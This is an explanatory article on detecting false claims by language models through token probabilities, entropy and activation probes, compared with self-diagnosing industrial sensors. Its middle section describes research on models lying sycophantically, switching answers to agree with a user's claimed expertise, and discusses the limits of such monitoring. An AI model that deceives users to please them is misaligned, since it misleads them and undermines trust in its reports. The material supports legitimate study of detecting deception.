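# Reading a language model's internal states to detect its false claims

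## What can be read inside a language model while it makes a claim?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots built on these models sometimes answer factual questions falsely, and the false answers tend to be as fluent as the true ones. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that older models often produced obvious nonsense, while errors in modern output are harder to spot. A reader who has only the answer has to check it elsewhere or take it on trust.

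Before writing each word, the model computes long lists of intermediate numbers and uses them to compute a probability for every word it could write next. Researchers have tried to use both to detect false claims. Some measure how widely the probabilities spread over the alternatives, usually with entropy. Others train a small classifier, called a probe, to pick out false statements from the intermediate numbers. Either signal would describe the state of the model rather than the facts the claim is about.

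### From a question to an answer

Alansari and Luqman use "Jeddah" as their example of a false answer to the question "What is the capital of Saudi Arabia?" The correct answer is Riyadh.

The program first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may be split into three or four. Each model has a fixed set of tokens. Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 128,256. The "70B" stands for its roughly 70 billion weights, which are numbers that are set during training and stay the same while the model answers questions.

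Next, the model turns each token into a list of 8,192 numbers and sends the lists through 80 layers, or stages of calculation. Each layer takes a token's current list, mixes in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, and puts out a new list of the same length. That new list is the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. At the start, the list for the question mark reflects little more than the punctuation mark itself. Many layers later, it can carry information about the whole question, including which country the question is about.

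A model with eighty layers of 8,192 numbers each produces 655,360 numbers for a single token, or about 13 million for a twenty-token answer. No position in the list stands for "geography" or "true", and whatever information the activations hold lies mostly in patterns across many positions. There seem to be far fewer such patterns than positions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.3-70B for signs of truthfulness and estimated that nearly all the variation among their statements lay along fewer than 100 directions, out of a possible 8,192. They kept only every fifth layer to save storage and computing, and chose layer 33 after comparing results.

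After the last layer, the model converts the activation of the most recent token into one score for each token in its stock. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

Suppose that the model has written "The capital of Saudi Arabia is", and that the next-token probabilities are 0.90 for "Riyadh", 0.06 for "Jeddah", 0.01 for "Dammam" and 0.03 for everything else combined. (These figures are made up and assume that each city takes one token.) The program can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Chatbots commonly do something close to the second. With a random draw, this model would answer "Jeddah" about six times in a hundred, from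 exactly the same internal state that usually produces "Riyadh". The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one.

The token probability of "Riyadh" in this example is 0.90. Programmers usually see this probability as a logarithm, called a "logprob". The natural logarithm of 0.90 is about −0.11 and that of 0.06 is about −2.81, so a logprob nearer zero means a more probable token. The 0.90 is the probability of one particular continuation of the text, not the probability that the claim is true. The model could also have made the same claim by continuing with "the city of Riyadh".

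### Three ways of being wrong

A model that answers "Jeddah" may do so for quite different reasons.

A language model that makes a false claim may be lying, meaning that its claim contradicts what it otherwise represents or reports as true. For example, a model may answer "Riyadh" when asked neutrally for the capital of Saudi Arabia, but agree with a user who introduces himself as a geographer and says he believes the capital is Jeddah.

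Or the model may be making a sincere error. In that case, it answers "Jeddah" however the question is worded, and its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer. As far as anyone can tell, it represents the falsehood as true.

A confabulation has no settled belief behind it at all. Capitals are a poor example here, because models see them so often in training. A better one is the birthday of a minor official of the last century. The sentence needs a date, so the model supplies one, and on a second try it may supply another. (Many writers use "confabulation" more loosely, for any false claim made without intent to deceive, which takes in sincere errors as well.)

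The distinction between confabulation, sincere error and lying depends on "belief", meaning a state by which the model takes something to be true. Whether language models have such states is disputed, but the distinction is still useful because the three should differ in the model's internal states. In a confabulation, the probabilities should be spread over many candidate answers. In a sincere error, they may be as concentrated on the wrong answer as they are on the right one in other cases, and the activations may also resemble those of a true statement. In a lie, something in the activations might still correspond to "Riyadh" while the model writes "Jeddah". Measurements may contradict some of these expectations.

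Researchers who study lies in language models need a stand-in for belief, and they usually use the model's own answer under neutral conditions. Ying and colleagues asked a model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, with no further context, and recorded its answers as its "true belief". They then repeated the questions with an invented user biography, such as one describing a user who has a mathematics doctorate from Berkeley and believes the answer is A. They counted the response as a lie if the model switched from its first answer to the user's. They paired each lie with a case that had the same question and biography, but in which the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its original one.

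The main merit of this procedure is that it separates honesty from accuracy. Dropping the first answer counts as a lie even if that answer was wrong, so a lie can be true if the user happens to be right. The weakness is that the procedure treats one answer as the model's belief. A model that only slightly favored its first answer and then deferred to a self-declared expert seems more unsure than dishonest. Some of the "lies" collected this way could be cases where the model had no settled belief.

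The word "hallucination" blurs these distinctions further. Alansari and Luqman define it as content that is fluent and grammatical but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. This definition depends only on the output, not on what the model represented internally. It covers the model that calls Jeddah the capital, and also their example of a model that names Sarah Collins as the first person to travel to Mars, in 2022. Sincere errors and confabulations both qualify, and if the definition is read literally, so do lies. The survey describes hallucinations as typically unintended, but it means unintended by the designer or the user. It also mentions, among the sources of error, that models may alter information to suit what the input seems to call for, which is close to the behaviour that Ying and colleagues classify as sycophantic lying. A result on "hallucination detection"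 may therefore concern any mixture of the three, and finding out which requires checking how the researchers collected their false claims.

### Scoring a detector

A detector of false claims, whatever it reads, gives each claim a number, and a higher number means more suspect. Suppose a detector scores ten claims, five of them false and five true, and somebody lines them up from most to least suspect:

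| Score | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is | false | false | true | false | false | true | true | false | true | true |

The detector flags every claim that scores above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, it flags four of the five false claims, a detection rate of 80%, and one of the five true claims, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 reduces the false-alarm rate to zero, but the detection rate drops to 40%. Catching all five false claims requires a threshold below 0.30, such as 0.25, at which the detector also flags three of the five true claims.

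Since every threshold gives a different pair of rates, researchers like to summarize the whole ranking with one number. The most common is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. The example has five false claims and five true ones, which make 25 pairs. The top two false claims score above all five true ones, the next two score above four each, and the last scores above two. That makes 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 20 pairs in the right order, and an AUROC of 20/25, or 0.80.

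A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank true claims as more suspect than false ones. One probe that Ying and colleagues tested on material unlike its training data scored about 0.28.

Detectors with the same AUROC can make very different errors. A second detector might rank four of the false claims highest, then all five true ones, then the last false claim. It also gets 20 of the 25 pairs right, so its AUROC is also 0.80. But it can catch four of the five false claims without a false alarm, while the first detector can catch only two. It can catch the fifth only by flagging every claim. A sincere error could produce this pattern if the model's internal states looked exactly like those for a true statement. AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, the share of all claims that are false, so a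 user who wants to know how likely a flagged claim is to be false needs that figure too.

### Who can read the signals

Meta has published the weights of Llama-3.3-70B, so anybody with suitable hardware can run the model and record every activation and probability. This made Ying and colleagues' work possible, and they repeated the main findings on smaller open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where its staff can in principle read everything, while customers send text and get text back. Developers who connect their software to a closed model have sometimes received token probabilities along with the text, but not activations.

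Even token probabilities have become harder to get. The September 3 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, which the company calls its most capable model, does not support log probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* states more generally that a request must leave them out unless the developer has switched off reasoning, the work a model does before its final answer. Developers can switch off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. This suggests that the first three still return token probabilities with reasoning off, though OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

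Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested somewhat older OpenAI models and reported that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all returned the log probability of the chosen token. They got server errors when they asked GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives per token, although one developer noted that a request for twenty later worked on GPT-5.4. Without the alternatives, nobody can compute how widely the probabilities spread.

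Google used to offer log probabilities for its Gemini models but has dropped them from newer ones. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. Later, a developer in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* found that requests for log probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had worked until that day, now failed with a message that the model did not support them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, forum user J_Kvt asked Google whether this was a bug. The reply was that it was "WAI" (working as intended) and that the 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. A forum reply is weak evidence of company policy, but this one is consistent with the error message.

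Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers an interface for software written for OpenAI's. The log-probability field in this interface is always empty, according to *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's compatibility guide. The guide's statement covers only this interface.

An outsider can examine a model like Llama-3.3-70B completely and GPT-6 Astra hardly at all. A customer of a closed model can still ask it the same question many times and compare the answers, without access to its internals. But public research on activations has to use models with open weights. For now, mostly the companies themselves could check whether the results hold for the strongest closed models.

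Researchers who have access still have to show that the signals are useful. They need to find out how well token probabilities and probes separate false claims from true ones, especially in text the model wrote itself. They also need to find out how far a detector that works on one subject, such as geography, carries over to medicine or to flattery. Published results on this conflict, and Ying and colleagues wrote their paper partly to reconcile them. When a signal does work, researchers still need to determine whether it tracks the truth, what the model represents as true, or only the answer a user would expect.

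## How do measuring instruments report their own faults?

A flow meter in a chemical plant, like a language model, can give a wrong reading that looks like a right one. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades, and many instruments now output signals about their own condition, called self-diagnostics, alongside the measurement. Entropy and probe scores would be self-diagnostics for a language model, if they work. The history of ordinary instruments gives some idea of what they would have to do to count as working.

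### A fault that looks like a change in the flow

A traditional industrial sensor reports its measurement to the control system as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. The control system receives no other information from the sensor, so it cannot distinguish a rise in the measured quantity from a fault that raises the current.

Henry and Duta (2004), in *Advances in Self-Validating Instrumentation*, describe the remedy that a research group at Oxford University began to develop in 1988. The group, which included Henry, started with a Coriolis mass flow meter. In this meter, liquid runs through a looped metal tube that electromagnets keep vibrating. The moving liquid twists the tube slightly, so that two points on it vibrate out of step, and the lag between them is proportional to the mass of liquid passing per second. The lag also depends on how stiff the tube is. Stiffness changes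 with temperature, so the meter contains a thermometer and corrects for it:

$$M = (K_1 T + K_0)\,\varphi F$$

Here $M$ is the mass flow, $T$ the temperature, $\varphi$ the lag, $F$ the vibration frequency, and $K_1$ and $K_0$ are constants that the maker finds by calibration.

When the thermometer on the Oxford test rig came disconnected, the temperature reading fell to about −110 °C within a few seconds. A tube that cold would be very stiff, and more liquid would have to flow to twist it as far, so the formula gave a flow about 7% higher than before, although the true flow had not changed. Anyone who saw the temperature would have known that something had broken, but control systems rarely used that reading, partly because the wires normally carried only one measurement. The flow reading alone showed a small step upward, just as it would if the flow had really increased.

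Automatic control makes this worse. In another run, a controller adjusted a valve to keep the flow reading at a target of 1.0. The thermometer input failed 30 seconds in. The reading jumped, the controller closed the valve a little, and by about 60 seconds the reading was back at 1.0 with its usual small wobble. But the meter was now reading about 6% too high, so the true flow was roughly 1.0/1.06, or 0.94, and would have stayed there for as long as the fault lasted.

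An operator who looked at the record afterwards would see a disturbance that lasted half a minute and then went away. A brief rise in pressure or a valve that slipped open could have caused the same disturbance. In either case, the controller would have fixed the problem and the true flow would be back at 1.0. With the sensor fault, the controller's correction made the true flow wrong.

### A test that ignores the flow

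Before the Oxford group's work, engineers mostly looked for sensor faults in the measurements themselves. One method was to build a mathematical model of the plant and check whether the readings from several sensors fitted it, which could take hundreds of hours of expert work for each plant. Another was to look for odd patterns in a single sensor's signal. Both methods are limited because a measurement is supposed to follow the process, so the output of a better sensor shows less about the sensor itself.

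The group instead measured a mechanical property of the Coriolis meter, which they labeled $L$. The meter calculates $L$ from internal signals that never leave the device, using a hardware test that it runs on itself. Most changes in the process, including changes in the flow, barely affect $L$. The small effects that remain are easy to model, so a healthy meter's $L$ should stay within a narrow band.

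The researchers held the true flow constant and made one fault worse in steps. This fault was a temporary condition that the process itself can cause in the meter, not the broken thermometer. The flow reading fell, at first only gradually. In a real plant, a genuine fall in the flow could have produced the same drop in the reading, and a controller would have hidden the drop by opening the valve. However, $L$ responded strongly even when the fault was slight.

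Because $L$ hardly depends on what flows through the pipe, the same test works in every meter of that design, wherever a customer installs it. The manufacturer can therefore find out what each fault looks like on its customers' behalf. It sells thousands of meters, so it can afford to break some of them on purpose, which few owners of a single plant could do.

The group's software used a different check for the broken thermometer. It monitored the raw signal, which first dropped faster than any real temperature could and then settled at a value typical of a missing connection. The software could detect from the drop that the temperature reading was unusable, but it could identify the fault only once the signal had settled.

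### Value, uncertainty and status

A sensor that detects a fault must report it in a usable form. A simple "valid" or "invalid" flag discards good data, since many faults do little harm. Detailed fault codes keep more information, but there can be too many to interpret easily. Henry and Duta imagine a plant with 10,000 sensors of 20 types from 13 makers, which could produce many thousands of different fault events, each needing its own interpretation.

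The self-validating sensor, as the group called its design, instead outputs three things for each measurement. The validated value is the best available estimate of the quantity, corrected for any known fault. The uncertainty is a margin around that estimate that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The status describes how the sensor arrived at the value and has four main settings.

| Status | State of the raw reading | What a controller might do |
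|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Normal | Carry on |
| BLURRED | Impaired, but still related to the true value | Make gentler adjustments |
| DAZZLED | Useless, perhaps only briefly | Hold the valve where it is |
| BLIND | Useless, and likely to remain so | Switch to manual control or another sensor |

The response to BLIND is disruptive because it forces an operator to take over the plant. DAZZLED exists so that a momentary spike in the signal doesn't trigger that response.

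Gas bubbles in the liquid are a typical cause of a BLURRED reading. In the test that Henry and Duta report, injected air caused an error of about 20% in the raw flow reading. The meter detected the bubbles and corrected the reading, bringing it close to an independent estimate of the true flow. It also raised its uncertainty from about 0.2% to about 2%, because the correction is less exact than a normal measurement.

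In the DAZZLED and BLIND states there is nothing to correct, so the sensor falls back on past experience. The group simulated a sensor that failed while reading 60 units, with an uncertainty of 5. In the past, the quantity had never changed by more than 3 units a second, and 95% of the time it had been between 0 and 100. Ten seconds after the failure, the last good reading therefore gives an estimate of 60 ± 35, while the long-run record gives 50 ± 50. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two estimates and $w_1$ and $w_2$ their uncertainties, the sensor combines them as

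$$x = \frac{w_2^2\,x_1 + w_1^2\,x_2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2}, \qquad w = \frac{w_1 w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}$$

which comes to about 57 ± 29. The estimate then drifts toward 50 as the last good reading gets older. This is honest about how little the sensor has to go on, but it assumes that the process is still behaving as it used to. If some upheaval in the plant caused the failure, the true value may lie well outside the margin.

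The same fault can greatly affect one measurement and barely affect another. When the group disconnected the thermometer of its prototype, the status of the temperature reading changed to DAZZLED and then to BLIND, and its uncertainty grew from about 2 °C to 7 °C. The status of the flow reading changed only to BLURRED. With a sensible temperature estimate replacing −110 °C in the formula, the uncertainty of the flow rose from 0.008 to 0.0095 kilograms per second, on a flow of about 2.5. A user therefore can't judge from a fault warning alone how far to doubt a particular reading, because someone must first have worked out how the fault affects that measurement.

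### Faults that no internal test can find

The Oxford group did not think that a sensor could find all its own faults. It may miss calibration drift, a slow change in the relation between the measured quantity and the reading. Drift doesn't break anything or make the signal jump, and from the sensor's own data, a slow rise caused by drift may be indistinguishable from one caused by a change in the process. In the group's design, the sensor then requests information from the control and maintenance systems, which have data from other sensors and a record of when a technician last calibrated this one.

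The old standard kilogram is an extreme case. From 1889 to 2019, a platinum-alloy cylinder near Paris defined the unit, so its mass was always one kilogram by definition. Boyd explains in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021) that the cylinder could gain mass from contaminants in the air and lose it through cleaning or scuffing. Metrologists suspected a change only when they compared it with other prototypes and found that the masses had diverged.

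One way to deal with drift is to build a reference into the instrument. Thermocouples, which are common sensors for high temperatures, drift with use and are often hard to remove for recalibration. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has developed thermocouples that contain a small piece of metal with a known melting point (NPL, *Self-validating thermocouples*). When the surroundings heat up past that point, the reading pauses while the metal melts, and any difference between the paused reading and the melting point is error. *Integrated self-validating thermocouples with a reference temperature up to 1329 C* (Tucker, 2018) reports on versions that NPL and its partners tested in industry, which are no bigger on the outside than ordinary thermocouples. The check is direct, but it measures the error at only one temperature, and only when the furnace passes through that temperature.

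Another way is to compare several sensors. Henry and Duta treat two readings of the same quantity as consistent if

$$\frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}} < 1$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their uncertainties. Two healthy sensors will fail this test about 5% of the time by chance. If they fail it persistently, one of them is probably faulty, but it takes at least a third sensor to show which. The usual rule is to distrust the sensor that disagrees with the majority. This assumes that faults are rare, and it also needs them to be independent. Three thermocouples of the same make in the same furnace may well drift together, and they would go on agreeing with each other.

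### Telling a result from an artifact

Physicists face a more general version of the problem. When a new apparatus shows something unexpected, the result may be a real phenomenon or an artifact, an effect of the apparatus itself. Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of physics, has collected the strategies experimenters use to argue that a result is real. *Experiment in Physics* (1998), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists seven of them with examples, plus two from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Boyd gives a later version of the list with ten.

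Three of these strategies are particularly useful for self-diagnosis. One is to check that the apparatus reproduces a known phenomenon. For example, hydrogen emits light at a well-known set of wavelengths called the Balmer series, and a new spectrometer that gets those wrong should not be trusted for other measurements. A thermocouple that contains a material with a known melting point can check itself in the same way.

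Experimenters can also check that the apparatus reproduces a known artifact. Chemists measuring the infrared spectra of organic molecules sometimes had to mix the sample into an oil paste. They knew the oil's spectrum, so they expected to see it on top of the sample's own and were reassured when they did. The manufacturer does something similar when it breaks a flow meter to see whether $L$ changes.

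The third strategy is to eliminate other explanations. When scientists claimed that a spacecraft had recorded electric discharges in Saturn's rings, they argued that faulty data transmission, lightning, dust and the planet's environment could not have caused the signal. A sensor whose status is CLEAR lets its user rule out some faults in the same way, but only those it can detect.

The other strategies mostly need something from outside the instrument, such as a different type of instrument that gives the same result, a well-supported theory that predicts it, or an analyst who sets the criteria for good data without knowing what result those criteria will give. According to the encyclopedia, no strategy or fixed combination of them guarantees a correct result.

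Boyd ranks the list by importance. She considers calibration, an adequate understanding of the apparatus and the elimination of plausible errors necessary, along with statistics where they apply. Independent confirmation and blind analysis are desirable, and reproducing known artifacts is optional. This ranking seems right for a spectrometer, which can be checked against hydrogen's known spectrum without reproducing the artifact from oil, but wrong for a self-diagnostic, which is supposed to detect artifacts. If nobody has tested the self-diagnostic on a real fault, we know only that it reports no fault when nothing is wrong, which would also be true if it were disconnected.

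### Five requirements for a self-diagnostic

The flow meter and Franklin's strategies together suggest what to ask of any signal that supposedly warns of an instrument's errors:

1. It responds to the fault.
2. It does not respond to the quantity that the instrument measures.
3. Its makers calibrated it on faults that occur in use.
4. They state the range in which it is valid.
5. They know which faults it misses, and somebody checks for those from outside.

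The $L$ test meets the first two by design, but it is much less clear whether any signal inside a language model meets all five.

Physicists who search for gravitational waves take great care to check whether the channels they use to detect faults also respond to the waves. The two LIGO detectors in the United States measure tiny changes in the length of their long arms, while thousands of auxiliary channels monitor the equipment and its surroundings. If one of these channels shows a disturbance at the same moment as a possible gravitational wave, analysts may reject the event as noise. But if the channel also responds to gravitational waves, they would be rejecting real ones, and the strongest would be the most likely to be rejected.

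The physicists therefore test each channel by imitating a gravitational wave. They shake the detector's output in a known way and look for channels that react. They use an imitation because they can't produce a real wave on demand, though the sociologist Harry Collins, as Boyd relates, doubts that such a stand-in can settle whether an apparatus works. *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts of the Fourth* (Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues, 2026) classifies about 5,000 channels this way and counts a channel as "safe" only if it shows no response. *Virgo Detector Characterization and Data Quality* (2022) reports that a similar test at Virgo, the European detector, found 69 unsafe channels among about 2,500.

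That is under 3%, but experts could not have listed all the unsafe channels in advance. *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Observing Runs* (2021) describes a set of channels in the alignment system at the Livingston site that physicists had thought were far enough from the main measurement to be safe, but very loud test signals showed up in them. Showing that a diagnostic is independent of the measurement therefore requires varying the measured quantity and checking whether the diagnostic changes, not just arguing from the instrument's design.

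Even the loudest signals that the team could inject in these tests, about 500 times the noise, were too weak to expose every channel it suspected. Magnetometers near the electronics that move the mirrors, for instance, would probably respond to a louder signal. The team accepted this limit because it did not expect any real gravitational wave to be louder than its test signals. A channel that passes has therefore been shown to be safe only up to about that loudness.

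Calibrating on realistic faults is easy to get wrong. Engineers train classifiers to recognize damaged bearings from a machine's vibrations, and many have tested them on recordings of the same bearings they used in training. A classifier can then do well by recognizing the peculiarities of one bearing instead of the signs of damage. On a well-known collection of recordings, accuracy fell significantly when researchers split the data into training and test sets by the size of the fault instead of the load on the motor. The earlier figures were correct for the test, but they were little guide to how the classifier would perform on a new machine.

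Chemical plants have to plan for faults that diagnostics miss, because their emergency shutdown systems may sit idle for years and then have to work. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls dangerous failures "undetected" if the system's own diagnostics do not reveal them. Operators look for these failures with periodic proof tests.

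Proof tests also miss some faults. The trade article *Safety* points out that engineers often overlook proof test coverage, the fraction of undetected dangerous failures that the test can find. Suppose a shutdown system can fail dangerously in 100 equally likely ways, and its diagnostics catch 80 of them. A proof test with a coverage of 0.7 would find 14 of the remaining 20. The other six would stay hidden until somebody devised a better test or the plant needed the system in an emergency.

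## How well do token probabilities flag a false claim?

When a model is uncertain about the next token, it spreads its probability over many tokens. A reader can therefore detect uncertainty by checking how probable the chosen token was, or how widely the model spread its probability. This takes almost no extra compute, less than any other check, because the model already calculates these probabilities when it generates text.

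### Computing the spread

The log probability describes only the token that the model wrote. Entropy takes in all the alternatives:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and $\ln n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally.

For the made-up probabilities in the Saudi capital example (0.90, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.03), the entropy is 0.095 + 0.169 + 0.046 + 0.105, or about 0.41 nats, if we count "everything else" as one token. Suppose a user then asks for a minor official's birthday, and the model gives five months probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The entropy is about 1.54 nats, nearly four times as high. The log probability of the most likely month is −1.20, compared with −0.11 for "Riyadh", so both signals indicate that the birthday is more doubtful.

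A token's log probability and the entropy of the next-token distribution don't always agree on how uncertain the model is. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a log probability of −0.69 whether the remaining probability belongs to one other token or is split evenly among a thousand. The entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 4.15 in the second.

An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so long answers look doubtful just for being long. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.35. Researchers often divide the sum by the number of tokens to correct for this.

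### One fact in several wordings

A wide spread can also mean that the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose the model would always answer Riyadh, but might start with "Riyadh" (0.40), "The" (0.35) or "It" (0.25). The entropy of the first token is 1.08 nats, more than twice as high as in the example where the model might have answered "Jeddah". First-token entropy is therefore an imperfect self-diagnostic, because it also rises with harmless variation in wording.

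Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed to measure the spread over meanings instead of words. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, drawing tokens at random each time.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model, GPT-3.5, makes this judgement.
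3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

The probability of a group is the combined probability of the answers in it. If the token probabilities are unavailable, the group's share of the ten answers will do, and the researchers found that this version performs about as well. Suppose that six of the ten answers put the official's birthday on 3 March, three on 13 March and one on 9 May. The semantic entropy is

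$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give zero, however they were worded, and ten different dates would give 2.30.

The result depends on which answers the second model counts as having the same meaning. The researchers asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

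"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" reports tests of six models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for ordinary entropy corrected for length. P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token that means "true".

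These figures measure how well semantic entropy detects all wrong answers. The researchers claim only that it detects wrong answers that vary from one attempt to the next, and it cannot detect others. They therefore treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations, which is reasonable if the model repeats the other errors in the test set every time.

Longer texts need an extra step, because a model that writes a biography twice may mention different facts each time without being unsure of any of them. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy over these answers again beat the alternatives, including asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

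The version based on shares measures only how consistently the model repeats itself, so it is a useful baseline for internal signals. A reading of the model's internal states from a single answer is worth having if it flags false claims as well as this method, which requires generating ten answers and comparing them.

### Reading the first token

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, argue that for short factual answers, most of the information is already there when the model begins to write. Their signal, first-token confidence, uses the entropy at the first token that carries content, after any punctuation or a prefix such as "Answer:". They keep the 100 most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

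$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. The Riyadh example would score 0.91 and the birthday example 0.66.

The study tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 1,000 factual questions from each of two datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. For comparison, it also sampled ten extra answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and recorded what share agreed with the model's main answer. This measure is closely related to semantic entropy, but it doesn't depend on how the disagreeing answers are divided among other meanings.

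| AUROC, average of three models | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.705 | 0.695 |

First-token confidence had a statistically significant advantage over sampling in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that it matches sampling. It takes about an eleventh of the compute needed to generate the text. The two signals overlap heavily, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average over first-token confidence alone.

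The first token probably works so well here because the questions ask for a name or a place, and different names usually begin with different tokens. Differences in wording also matter little when the answer is a word or two. But the first token's probability can be high even when the model gives a low probability to the surname that follows a first name, or to the year that follows "December 15". Gabriel and Wang don't claim that their results extend to long answers, to larger models, or to falsehoods that the model writes with high confidence. Another language model, from the same family as one of those tested, marked the answers as right or wrong.

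### Testing a whole answer

For longer answers, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use the entropy at every token. From all the tokens in answers known to be correct, they build a reference curve $\hat F_0(z)$, the share of tokens with an entropy of $z$ or less. They then test the hypothesis that a new answer's entropies come from the same distribution, and flag the answer if they reject the hypothesis.

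The test statistic is the Calibrated Entropy Score,

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

where $\bar h$ is the answer's average entropy and $h_{\max}$ its highest. Suppose the average is higher than 70% of the reference entropies and the maximum is higher than 98% of them. The score is then $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.98}$, or 0.83. Including the maximum helps when a long answer has one doubtful name or number among many routine words, since an average would dilute it.

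The paper proves that the reference curve gets closer to the true one as the number of correct answers grows. With 500 correct answers, the chance that the curve is off by more than 0.1 at any point is below one in 10,000. It also proves that false alarms and misses both become exponentially rarer as answers get longer, provided that wrong answers have higher average and maximum entropy than correct ones.

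The second guarantee is weak for answers of ordinary length. If a model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, like Llama-3.3-70B, and the threshold for average entropy is half a nat above the mean for correct answers, the paper's formula caps the false-alarm rate at 93% for a 20-token answer and 40% for a 256-token answer. Real rates may be far lower, but the proof doesn't show that they are.

Both guarantees also assume that the entropies within an answer are independent draws from one distribution. Villani and colleagues concede that this isn't strictly true but expect it to hold approximately. Long names are an obvious exception, since the first token may be uncertain and the rest almost certain once it is known.

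The experiments covered ten models and eight sets of questions. Correct and wrong answers had significantly different entropy distributions in 72 of the 80 combinations, but the differences were small. The largest gap between the two curves was typically 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, the Calibrated Entropy Score had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74, depending on the questions, while semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65. Across all the experiments, however, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable.

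The score barely improved on the plain average entropy, which reached 0.60 to 0.75 on the same model. The researchers built the reference curves from the same 500 answers they used to measure performance, so the figures may be slightly too high. A version that used no correctness labels did equally well, which suggests that reusing the answers made little difference. The researchers warn that the method becomes less effective on answers shorter than about ten tokens, where first-token confidence is the more natural choice.

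### When every sample gives the same false answer

If the model gives the same false answer ten times, semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens across seven datasets and four models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong.

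The lowest figure came from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions. For the question "How many jurors sit in a criminal trial?", the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Sampled answers to such a question may disagree and all be right, so semantic entropy can flag correct answers as well as miss false ones.

The 99% came from summaries of invented financial reports, written to contain similar names and nearby figures. This number probably overstates how often the model repeated itself. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough, instead of checking whether the answers implied each other. Two summaries that differ only in one sum of money would easily end up in the same group.

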